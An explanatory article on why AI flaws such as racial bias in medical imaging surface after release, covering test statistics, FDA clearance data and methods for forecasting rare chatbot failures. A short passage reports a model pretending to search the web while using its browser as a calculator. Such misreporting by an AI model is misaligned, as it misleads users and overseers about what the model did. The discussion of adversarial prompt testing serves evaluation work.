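# AI flaws found after release: racial bias in medical imaging and other cases that testing missed

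## What it means for a flaw to be found after release

A flaw in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a property that causes wrong, unfair or harmful results, whether or not anyone attacks the system. Developers test for flaws before release, which is when a system becomes available to its users or patients, but they miss some. Those flaws emerge later through complaints, hospital studies, regulators' records or outside research. Racial bias in medical imaging is one common case. Software that reads X-rays or other scans may, for example, make more mistakes on Black patients than on white ones.

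In *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, published by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) in April 2025, Andrew Myers writes that companies have relied on in-house teams or pre-approved contractors to find flaws, and that these have proved inadequate. Myers gives racial bias in medical imaging as an example and adds that people can often discover such flaws only "once models are live and in use by millions of users". The article introduces a proposal for a shared system of flaw reports and cites no study for the remark about medical imaging.

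That remark covers several different situations. The proposal concerns general-purpose AI, which mostly means chatbots and the models behind them. Clinicians, by contrast, use medical imaging software on patients' behalf, and in the United States a regulator reviews it first. Much of the best-known evidence of racial bias in medical imaging, including findings that models more often misclassify sick patients as healthy in some groups, comes from research models that no company ever released. "Only" is also a strong word, because a flaw that surfaced after release may have been impossible to find earlier, or it may have been easy to find by spending an afternoon with the existing test results.

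### How developers build and test a model

To build and test software that looks for a lung disease on chest X-rays, a developer collects many images and labels each one according to whether the patient had the disease. The labels come from a reference standard, the best available way of establishing the truth, such as a biopsy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes three uses of such data in its glossary of AI terms. Developers use training data to build the model, tuning data to choose between a few candidate versions, and test data to estimate how well the finished model performs.

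Developers must never train a model on its test data. A model can fit its training images so closely that it does well on them and badly on new ones, so its score on the training images is a poor measure of how well it works. For medical products, the FDA also wants the test data to be independent of the training and tuning data. If developers look at the test results, adjust the model and test again, they gradually fit it to the test data too. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA therefore asks manufacturers to describe how they keep developers from seeing the test data.

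The finished model gives each X-ray a score, for instance between 0 and 1. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the output counts as a positive finding. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also raises more false alarms. Some products let the hospital change the threshold, so it may differ from the one used for the headline result.

Testing the software alone, which the FDA calls a standalone assessment, is also different from testing it with doctors using it. In a reader study, radiologists interpret images with and without the software, and the manufacturer compares the results. For software that helps doctors make decisions about medical images, the FDA typically treats the reader study as the main evidence.

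### What the scores measure

The invented figures below describe one test of the X-ray software on 11,000 patients at a single threshold. Group B could be any subgroup, meaning a part of the population whose results are measured separately.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 855 | 70 | 925 |
| Patients without the disease | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
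| Of these, flagged | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 70% | 92.5% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 48.7% | 41.2% | 48.1% |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, here 925 of 1,000, or 92.5%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom it flags, here 1,000 of 10,000, or 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. The software flagged 1,925 people and 925 of them were sick, so the value is 48.1%. It is low even though the other two figures look good, because healthy patients outnumber sick ones ten to one, so a 10% false positive rate produces more false positives than true positives.

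A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 92.5% sensitivity even though the software misses 30 in 100 sick patients in Group B, compared with 5 in 100 in Group A. Group B has little effect on the average because it makes up only a tenth of the sick patients, but it accounts for 30 of the 75 missed cases. The FDA's draft guidance warns that acceptable results in some subgroups may mask worse ones in others when the manufacturer evaluates only the total. The agency recommends separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital site and imaging equipment, but its recommendations do not bind manufacturers.

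Research papers also often report the AUC, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which doesn't depend on choosing a single threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The table above uses one threshold, so it gives only one point on the curve, which is not enough to calculate the AUC.

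Because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, it can hide a clinically important fault. Suppose the model gave every patient in Group B a score 0.1 lower than it would give an identical patient in Group A. The ranking within Group B would not change, so its AUC would equal Group A's, and someone who compared only the AUCs would conclude that the model treats the groups alike. But if both groups shared a threshold for flagging patients, the model would miss more of the sick patients in Group B.

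### Who does the testing

In-house testing is done by the developer's own staff before release. Contracted testing is done by outsiders whom the developer selects and gives access, usually on agreed terms. Independent testing is done by people the developer neither chose nor hired.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of the companies with the most capable general-purpose models rely on public information and public products. Assessors who get non-public information usually do so through a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. The paper argues for more auditing, and several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have both experience and a stake in its conclusions.

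If outsiders can get a product only once it is on sale, anything they find counts as found after release, even if the same test would have worked a month earlier. The timing of a discovery may reflect only who had access and when, not how hard the flaw was to see. Some evidence suggests that earlier access can help. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who examined models before release, identified safety issues that the developers then addressed. These testers do not fit neatly into either outside category, because the developer does not hire them but must let them in.

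Medical software also goes through regulatory review. Most AI devices reach the American market by the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer submits evidence to the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on sale. Most devices that take this route need no clinical data, according to the FDA's *Content of a 510(k)*. If the FDA accepts the comparison, it grants clearance, which is permission to sell. New kinds of device and high-risk ones have other routes. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, of which 96.2% were 510(k) clearances and 76.2% were in radiology.

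The company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review, arguing partly that radiologists readily detect changes that could make such software less safe or effective. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the agency's reply that a doctor often cannot know in time whether the software was right about a given patient. For example, only a biopsy can definitively show whether an alarm on a screening mammogram is true or false. The agency also reviewed several years of clearances for one type of software and found that it had put every application on hold, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results.

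Review catches some flaws, but use does not automatically reveal the rest. The flaw here is a higher rate of missed cases in Group B. A radiologist who learns of one missed case can't infer that rate from it, because most software misses some cases. To find the flaw, someone has to collect outcomes for many patients and compare the groups, which is the same work that a test before release would have required.

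### Four ways a flaw gets through

A hospital might discover the 70% figure for Group B a year after buying the software. The discovery alone would not show why nobody acted on the problem earlier. There are four possible explanations.

The simplest reason a flaw is found only after release is that nobody tested for it. The developer computed the overall figure of 92.5%, was satisfied and stopped. If the test data record which patients belong to Group B, the developer could have found the flaw in those data before any hospital or millions of people used the system.

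Developers of general-purpose models tend to report little about social impacts such as bias. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 post-release sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored each for detail on seven topics, including bias, privacy and unequal performance between groups, from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result in context). Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

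Part of that gap arises because the team searched for outside papers on each topic by keyword. A paper on bias was in the sample because it evaluated bias, while a developer's report was included whatever it covered. The low figure for developers is more informative, though it measures only what they report, and a company may run tests without publishing them. But one developer told the interviewers that such evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us", which suggests that many of the unreported evaluations were never run.

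In the second history, the developer did check Group B, but the test was too small to show the flaw. If the table were a tenth of its size, it would contain ten sick patients from Group B. With a true sensitivity of 70%, the software would catch nine or all ten about 15% of the time, and the developer would see a sensitivity of at least 90% and move on. Even a result of eight out of ten would be hard to interpret, because software with a true sensitivity of 95% catches eight or fewer about 9% of the time. A larger test would solve the problem if the developer could find enough sick patients from Group B.

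A flaw can also arise after release. The software may have worked equally well for both groups when it was tested, but then been used with patients, scanners or working habits that the test data did not contain. A difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it processes in use is called distribution shift. The FDA's glossary lists changes in patient demographics, disease trends and data collection methods among the causes. Radiologists who come to trust the software may also look less carefully at the images it leaves unflagged, so that doctor and software together miss more cases even though the software's own sensitivity has not changed.

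Regulation is poorly suited to AI systems that change after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA's system is based on evaluating a device at one point in time and expecting it to stay largely the same. Brundage and colleagues think that an accurate audit finding about a general-purpose system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as the model, the software around it and its users' behaviour change.

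The only flaws that a test cannot possibly find without reproducing real use are those that use creates. More test images from the same source would not help. But a developer who foresees a new type of scanner can test on it, and the FDA's draft guidance asks manufacturers to check robustness against reasonably foreseeable changes where the risk warrants it. A trial run in a few hospitals also reproduces much of real use before general release. These measures still miss changes that nobody thought of, or that appear only at a scale no trial can match.

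The last possibility is that someone noticed the flaw and the developer released the system anyway. The developer saw 70% and either judged it tolerable or ran out of time. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a product meets its launch date. Such pressure is a possible motive, but showing that it led to a particular release requires internal documents or a witness.

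An outside reader cannot distinguish this case from one in which nobody tested, because in both the release report has no figure for Group B. One developer whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said the company considers bias to a reasonable extent, but not as a priority, and added, "it's something we downplay". If that company's reports had no result on bias, a reader could not tell whether no one had run the test or someone had run it and disliked the result.

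## What a finite test can rule out

If the test cases resemble real use, a passed test puts an upper limit on how often a system fails, which a short calculation can give. The limit is never zero, and for a product with hundreds of millions of users, even a very low failure rate can mean thousands of failures a week. Test cases often don't resemble real use, and adding more of the same kind doesn't help.

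### Rare failures

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 conversation out of 100,000, and its developer tests it on 10,000 conversations. Let p be the failure rate and n the number of test conversations. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, all of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

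1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

Nine times out of ten, the developer sees no dangerous answer. The developer would have to test about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an April 2025 post about an update it had withdrawn. If each user had one conversation that week, a chatbot with this failure rate would give 5,000 dangerous answers. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, likewise expect events unseen during development to become prominent in use.

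In practice the developer doesn't know p and has only a clean record of n conversations. The usual approach is to find the highest failure rate at which a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the derivation. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For a simpler version, take natural logarithms of both sides, so that n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore:

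p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 10,000 test conversations can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At 500 million conversations a week, that rate would still allow up to about 150,000 failures a week. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but this test is too small to show that.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and apply it to subgroups too, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If X-ray software catches all ten sick patients in a small subgroup, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26% on the share it misses, so it could still miss one such patient in four. The 3/n shortcut, which is rough for so few patients, gives 30%.

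The calculation also depends on graders, whether people or programs, recognising each failure. If they overlook half of the dangerous answers, the limit doubles to about 6/n.

### Small subgroups

In racial bias in medical imaging, the statistical problem is usually a small sample rather than a rare failure. A system that misses 20% of cancers in one group fails often, but the test may include few patients from that group who have cancer.

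Suppose that mammography software has a sensitivity of 90% in Group A and 80% in Group B, and that the developer compares n cancers from each. A sensitivity measured on n cancers varies by chance around its true value p, with variance p(1 − p)/n. The variance of the difference between two groups is the sum of their variances, here (0.09 + 0.16)/n. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time and should detect a real gap 80% of the time. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test. Meeting both targets requires the true gap to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the standard error, which is the square root of the variance. Solving for n gives:

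n = 2.8² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196

The developer needs about 200 cancers per group. If screening finds 8 cancers per 1,000 women, that means about 25,000 screens per group. Smaller gaps are much harder to detect, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cancers needed.

| Sensitivities to tell apart | Comparisons made | Cancers per group | Screens per group |
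|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 1 | 196 | about 25,000 |
| 90% and 85% | 1 | 683 | about 85,000 |
| 90% and 80% | 20 | 373 | about 47,000 |

A large sample from the majority group can't make up for a small one from the minority group. In *KAISEN*, a study of fairness audits on synthetic data, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out that the sample size that matters is the number of positive cases in the smaller group. If Group B makes up a tenth of the women screened, the extra precision in Group A reduces the number of cancers needed in Group B only from 196 to about 133. Collecting those would take about 167,000 screens across both groups.

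Studies that are large enough for their main question are often too small to measure accuracy in subgroups. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the GEMINI study, which needed an estimated 65 cancers to compare an AI workflow with routine double reading and found 106. That is about half of what a single subgroup needs in the calculation above. Studies of tuberculosis software have the same problem. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* estimates that measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points for each sex would take 139 infected patients of each sex, or about 2,800 patients in total where 10% have the disease. One study it reviewed had 1,232 patients, of whom 139 were infected, men and women combined.

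Even a study of 45,602 women included too few cancers to settle most subgroup questions. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 25 of 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 cancers. For women imaged on Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI than with human readers, but the estimate came from 35 cancers and its 95% confidence interval ran from 14.3 points lower to no difference. The researchers observed no notable differences in performance between the AI and human arms across the subgroups. That is a fair description of the data, but with so few cancers, software with a serious fault on one type of machine could also have produced these results.

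Testing many subgroups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each comparison then needs stronger evidence, which raises the number of cancers required per group to 373. A developer who applied the correction but kept to 200 cancers would detect the 10-point gap only about 42% of the time.

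Testing intersections of subgroups, such as older Black women imaged on one maker's machine, takes even more data. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and three scanner makers make 120 combinations. For a disease as rare as breast cancer is in screening, finding 200 cases in each would take 3 million screens, even if all the combinations were equally common. In very small groups, no plausible result would count as evidence of unfairness. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes a case where software gives a negative result to 40% of the whole population. In a group of ten people, eight would have to receive a negative result before the statistical test detected unfairness.

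The developer must also think of the right subgroup. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined a mammography tool separately in women with earlier breast surgery or a biopsy clip, a group that results by age and race would not show. Roy and colleagues note that a clean audit may mean that there is no disparity, that the auditors examined the wrong features, or that the subgroup was too small, and that the reported result looks the same in each case. To know which it was, a reader needs the number of sick patients in each subgroup as well as the finding of "no significant difference".

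### When test cases differ from real use

All these formulas treat the test cases as a random draw from the cases the system will later process. Suppose a developer tests software on a million images without a failure. The rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in a million, but only for images like those in the test. If 2% of the images in use come from a type of scanner the test did not include, the software could fail on all of them and have an overall failure rate of 2%.

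*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) separates two kinds of distribution shift, which can occur together. The new scanner causes a covariate shift, a change in the images themselves. A prevalence shift is a change in how common the disease is. The X-ray software in the earlier invented example had a positive predictive value of 48.1% in a test where one patient in eleven was sick. In a screening programme where 8 in 1,000 are sick, it would flag about 7 sick people and 99 healthy ones per 1,000, so the value would fall to 6.9% even though the software works exactly as before. A developer who knows the prevalence in advance can calculate this drop on paper, but needs images from an unfamiliar scanner to measure that scanner's effect.

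Chatbots also undergo shifts, partly because new abilities lead to new uses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw failures that existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations.

Two models with the same test score can behave differently in use, and shift alone does not explain why. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, attributed this to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but rely on different features of the input. Similarly, someone who checks only that x + y = 10 can't tell whether x is 2 or 9. Which of these models the developer gets may depend on the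 random numbers used to start training.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values at the last stage of training. They compared the copies on 3,712 standard test images and on 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the unfamiliar camera than on the standard images, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth.

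The team then repeated the exercise with a model that classifies skin conditions. The accuracy gap between skin types was larger in some of its ten copies than in others, though all were trained with the same procedure. This evidence is weaker, because the variation looked greater than sampling noise would explain for only one skin type (p = 0.03), and the researchers described the analysis as exploratory. If the effect is real, a manufacturer that retrains its software could change how well it works for dark-skinned patients without changing its overall score.

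Testers can still find such a flaw before release, despite underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which measure results by subgroup, on deliberately different data, or on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a prostate cancer study, still lists the same three kinds. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) notes, however, that a real test under distribution shift needs a large, matched and labelled set of patients, which may not exist for rare conditions, underrepresented groups or new scanners.

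### Getting more out of a test

A developer needs 25,000 screens per group only if it waits for cancers to turn up in ordinary screening. It can instead build an enriched test set by combining 200 known cancers per group from hospital archives with images from healthy patients. This set can measure both sensitivity, which depends only on sick patients, and the false positive rate, which depends only on healthy ones. The positive predictive value then needs recalculating for the real prevalence. Archives also contain only the cancers that somebody found, and a hospital that treats few patients from Group B has few of their images. But a developer that collects cases from several hospitals can detect a 10-point gap in a sizeable ethnic group, so the size of an ordinary screening sample does not justify missing it.

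Chatbot testers can search for failures by writing or automatically optimising prompts to provoke bad behaviour. A search can find in an afternoon failures that random testing would take years to reach, but it does not show how often they will occur in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimisation can find failures too rare to matter, and can miss real ones by searching among the wrong kinds of prompt.

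Their own method estimates what will happen at a scale too large to test. It relies on the fact that a chatbot can answer the same query differently each time. A query that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt, and Jones and colleagues call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability. The forecast has five steps:

1. Collect a set of test queries, for example 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
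2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

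The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a broad class of distributions, the relationship in step 4 is close to linear far enough into the tail. In the invented example below, the developer measured the first two rows and extrapolated the last two. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln p halves.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest query | Chance that it elicits a dangerous answer |
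|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | about 3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7 | about 18% |

Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly produce no dangerous answer. But according to the forecast, 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a dangerous answer about once in every six attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried this mainly on Anthropic's models, with queries seeking instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is coarse if the decision to release depends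 on whether a failure will happen five times or fifty, but a clean test record alone gives no forecast.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, while real ones can be millions of times larger. Above all, the method requires test queries and real queries to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour.

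Estimating by brute force how likely a model is to give a harmful answer takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version and corrected for the change. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of an appearance. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful answers 95% of the time. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

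Their results also show how little a single answer reveals. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. On a single try, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries per request, they had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% and 63.9% of the requests, respectively. Ordinary rewording also changed the risk. Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request, but a 19% chance when the request was paraphrased. Testing only one wording of each request could therefore produce risk estimates that are wrong by several orders of magnitude.

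Importance sampling of this kind needs access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. Estimates for even rarer events are less dependable. Parulekar and Liu studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in very small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). Some existing methods often gave estimates of exactly zero, and another tended to overestimate.

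OpenAI has addressed the mismatch between test queries and real ones more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. They searched the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, used automated graders to count the known kinds, and compared the resulting forecasts with the rates after release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

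The replay predicted the direction of change better than a set of hard prompts that had previously made models misbehave. Across three model launches, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the hard prompts in 7. For extremist content, the hard prompts produced no unsafe answers from either GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, so they did not predict that the rate in actual use would rise from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 answers.

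The replay did less well against a much cruder forecast, which simply assumed the previous model's rates. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the replay would be more accurate for GPT-5.4, but the data did not support this over all 20 categories of misbehaviour. The replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially, but a forecast of "no change" is bound to do badly there, and nobody knows beforehand which categories those will be. The replay's worst forecast was for a model using its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, which engineers can reduce.

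The error also depends on the source of the conversations. When the team replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Outside researchers can use only the public conversations, because only the developer has the recent private ones.

Replay can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues wanted to be confident of finding any new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 answers. They required at least ten occurrences, assumed that their audit would never overlook a type that common, and allowed for up to ten new types. Under those conditions, a misbehaviour must appear 20 times on average to be found with confidence, a rate of about 0.003%. At 500 million conversations a week, a misbehaviour just below that rate could happen 14,000 times a week. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations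 has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million, and OpenAI still relies on adversarial testing for failures that rare.

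## What medical AI is tested on before it is cleared

Manufacturers send their full test results to the FDA, and the public gets a summary. In comments to the agency, the American College of Radiology (2026) called these summaries the public's primary source on a product's performance and limitations. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether a manufacturer tested its product on enough sick patients to detect a 10-point gap in sensitivity between subgroups, which takes about 200 per subgroup.

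Several research teams have read the summaries in bulk, starting from the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. The list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). It is incomplete because the agency finds devices mainly by searching their public documents for AI-related terms. It also grows so fast that surveys of it are soon out of date. *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports 331 authorisations in 2025, compared with fewer than two a year between 1995 and 2014.

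### What the public summaries contain

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covered all 903 devices on the list at the end of August 2024. Manufacturers reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%). According to their summaries, 218 (24%) had no such study, and there was no information either way for the other 180.

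Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, meaning they used existing images or records. Another 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 (2.4%) were randomised trials. The summaries did not identify the design of the other 259, some of which may also have been randomised trials. A retrospective study can still reveal a subgroup gap, for example by using a test set built from archived cancers.

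Information by sex was available for 145 of the 505 studies (29%) and by age for 117 (23%). As a share of all 903 devices, that is 16% and 13%. These figures may overstate how often accuracy was reported by subgroup, because Windecker and colleagues seem to have counted any breakdown of the participants, whether or not the manufacturer gave separate accuracy figures for men and women.

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter standard in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. They read the public summaries of 691 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and July 2023, and counted a bias assessment only where the manufacturer reported performance separately for different groups. Sixty devices (8.7%) qualified. Of these, 49 had results by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity (2.5% of all 691 devices) and one by skin tone.

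Fewer than half of the summaries included a sample size, and the median among those that did was 300 participants. The paper is inconsistent about whether these participants were used for training or testing. If they were used for testing, most of these studies were far too small to compare groups. A study of 300 people split into two equal groups would have only 150 cases per group, even if every participant had the disease.

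Manufacturers often don't report who was in a study. They also often leave out how well the software worked for those people, which is more useful to know. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers the 168 devices that the agency authorised in 2024. Of the summaries for these devices, 43.5% gave the participants' sex and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity. An earlier review of 692 devices, which the paper cites for comparison, found race or ethnicity in 3.6%.

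In the survey by Lin and colleagues, 2.5% of the devices from before 2021 had a reported bias assessment, compared with 19.3% of the later ones. In 2021 the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published principles for machine learning in medical devices, which call for representative data. The timing is consistent with the principles having had an effect, but manufacturers may have begun to test more subgroups or only to publish results they would previously have withheld.

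### Published studies

A result missing from an FDA summary might still appear in a journal. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, the review that Osaka Metropolitan University publicised in September 2026, covered 545 published studies of 252 radiology products. Of these studies, 392 reported a breakdown of patients by sex, age or race. Only 77 of those also reported the software's results for the same groups, and they covered 52 products. Eight studies reported both patient numbers and results by race or ethnicity.

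Unlike the FDA summaries, the papers showed no clear improvement over time. The team also found no clear difference between studies by authors with ties to the manufacturer and studies by authors without such ties, who were apparently no more likely to publish results by subgroup.

The review includes a formula for how much an overall figure can hide. A subgroup does worst when the software catches every sick patient outside it, so that all the misses fall inside. If S is the overall sensitivity and x is the subgroup's share of the sick patients, then:

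lowest possible subgroup sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S)/x

Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray product, had an average sensitivity of 84% across the studies that reported one. Women made up 47% of the patients on average. If they also made up 47% of the sick patients, the product's sensitivity for women could be as low as 66% (1 − 0.16/0.47). Asian patients typically made up 14% of the datasets that recorded race, so on the same assumption the product could miss every sick Asian patient and still have an overall sensitivity of 84%. That extreme is unlikely, and 16 of the 34 studies of this product did give some results by subgroup, but a reader who has only the overall figure can't rule it out.

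### Trials on patient outcomes

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined whether each AI medical device authorised up to December 5, 2025 had been tested to see if it made patients better off. They used a program to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, and searched medical papers for device names alongside outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

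Researchers linked 34 devices to registered trials. In 28 of those trials the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patient benefit, and in three it was something patients would notice directly, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function.

The figure of 34 understates how much prospective research exists. The search could miss a trial whose number was not on the FDA's page, and Windecker and colleagues had already found 53 prospective studies, 12 of them randomised, among fewer devices. However, the 34 include four studies that the team classified as retrospective.

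The figure of three has little bearing on racial bias. Mammography software that reduces deaths from breast cancer overall could still miss more cancers in Black women than in white women, and a trial showing the overall benefit would probably be too small to show the difference. The number of trials that compared groups of patients is more relevant. Nine of the 34 trials reported any subgroup analysis, and three reported one by race or ethnicity.

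| Survey | Records examined | What the team counted | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 devices, 1995–2023 | Results by race or ethnicity | 17 (2.5%) |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 devices, 2024 | Race or ethnicity of participants | 26 (15.5%) |
| *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* | 545 published studies | Patient numbers and results by race or ethnicity | 8 (1.5%) |
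| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 34 registered trials | Subgroup analysis by race or ethnicity | 3 (8.8%) |

### What a missing result means

None of these counts shows how many manufacturers tested their software by race. The FDA warns on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the summaries "do not include most of the information that may be submitted in an application". A manufacturer could have sent the agency a full breakdown by race and published only the overall figure. Abulibdeh and colleagues, severe critics of the system, accept that missing public evidence does not necessarily mean the FDA's oversight was deficient.

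The percentages are also lower because they count some devices that have no such result to report. The list includes whole PET/CT scanners, which do not detect any one disease and so have no sensitivity to split by race.

Still, if manufacturers routinely ran these tests, more of the results should have been published, because good results for every group would help sell a product. Such results are rare in both the summaries and the journals. Chen and colleagues searched both sources for information on 24 devices used with dementia patients and found nothing about the training or validation data for 12 of them, according to OPEN MINDS. The most likely explanation is that many manufacturers never compared the groups or had too few patients to draw useful conclusions.

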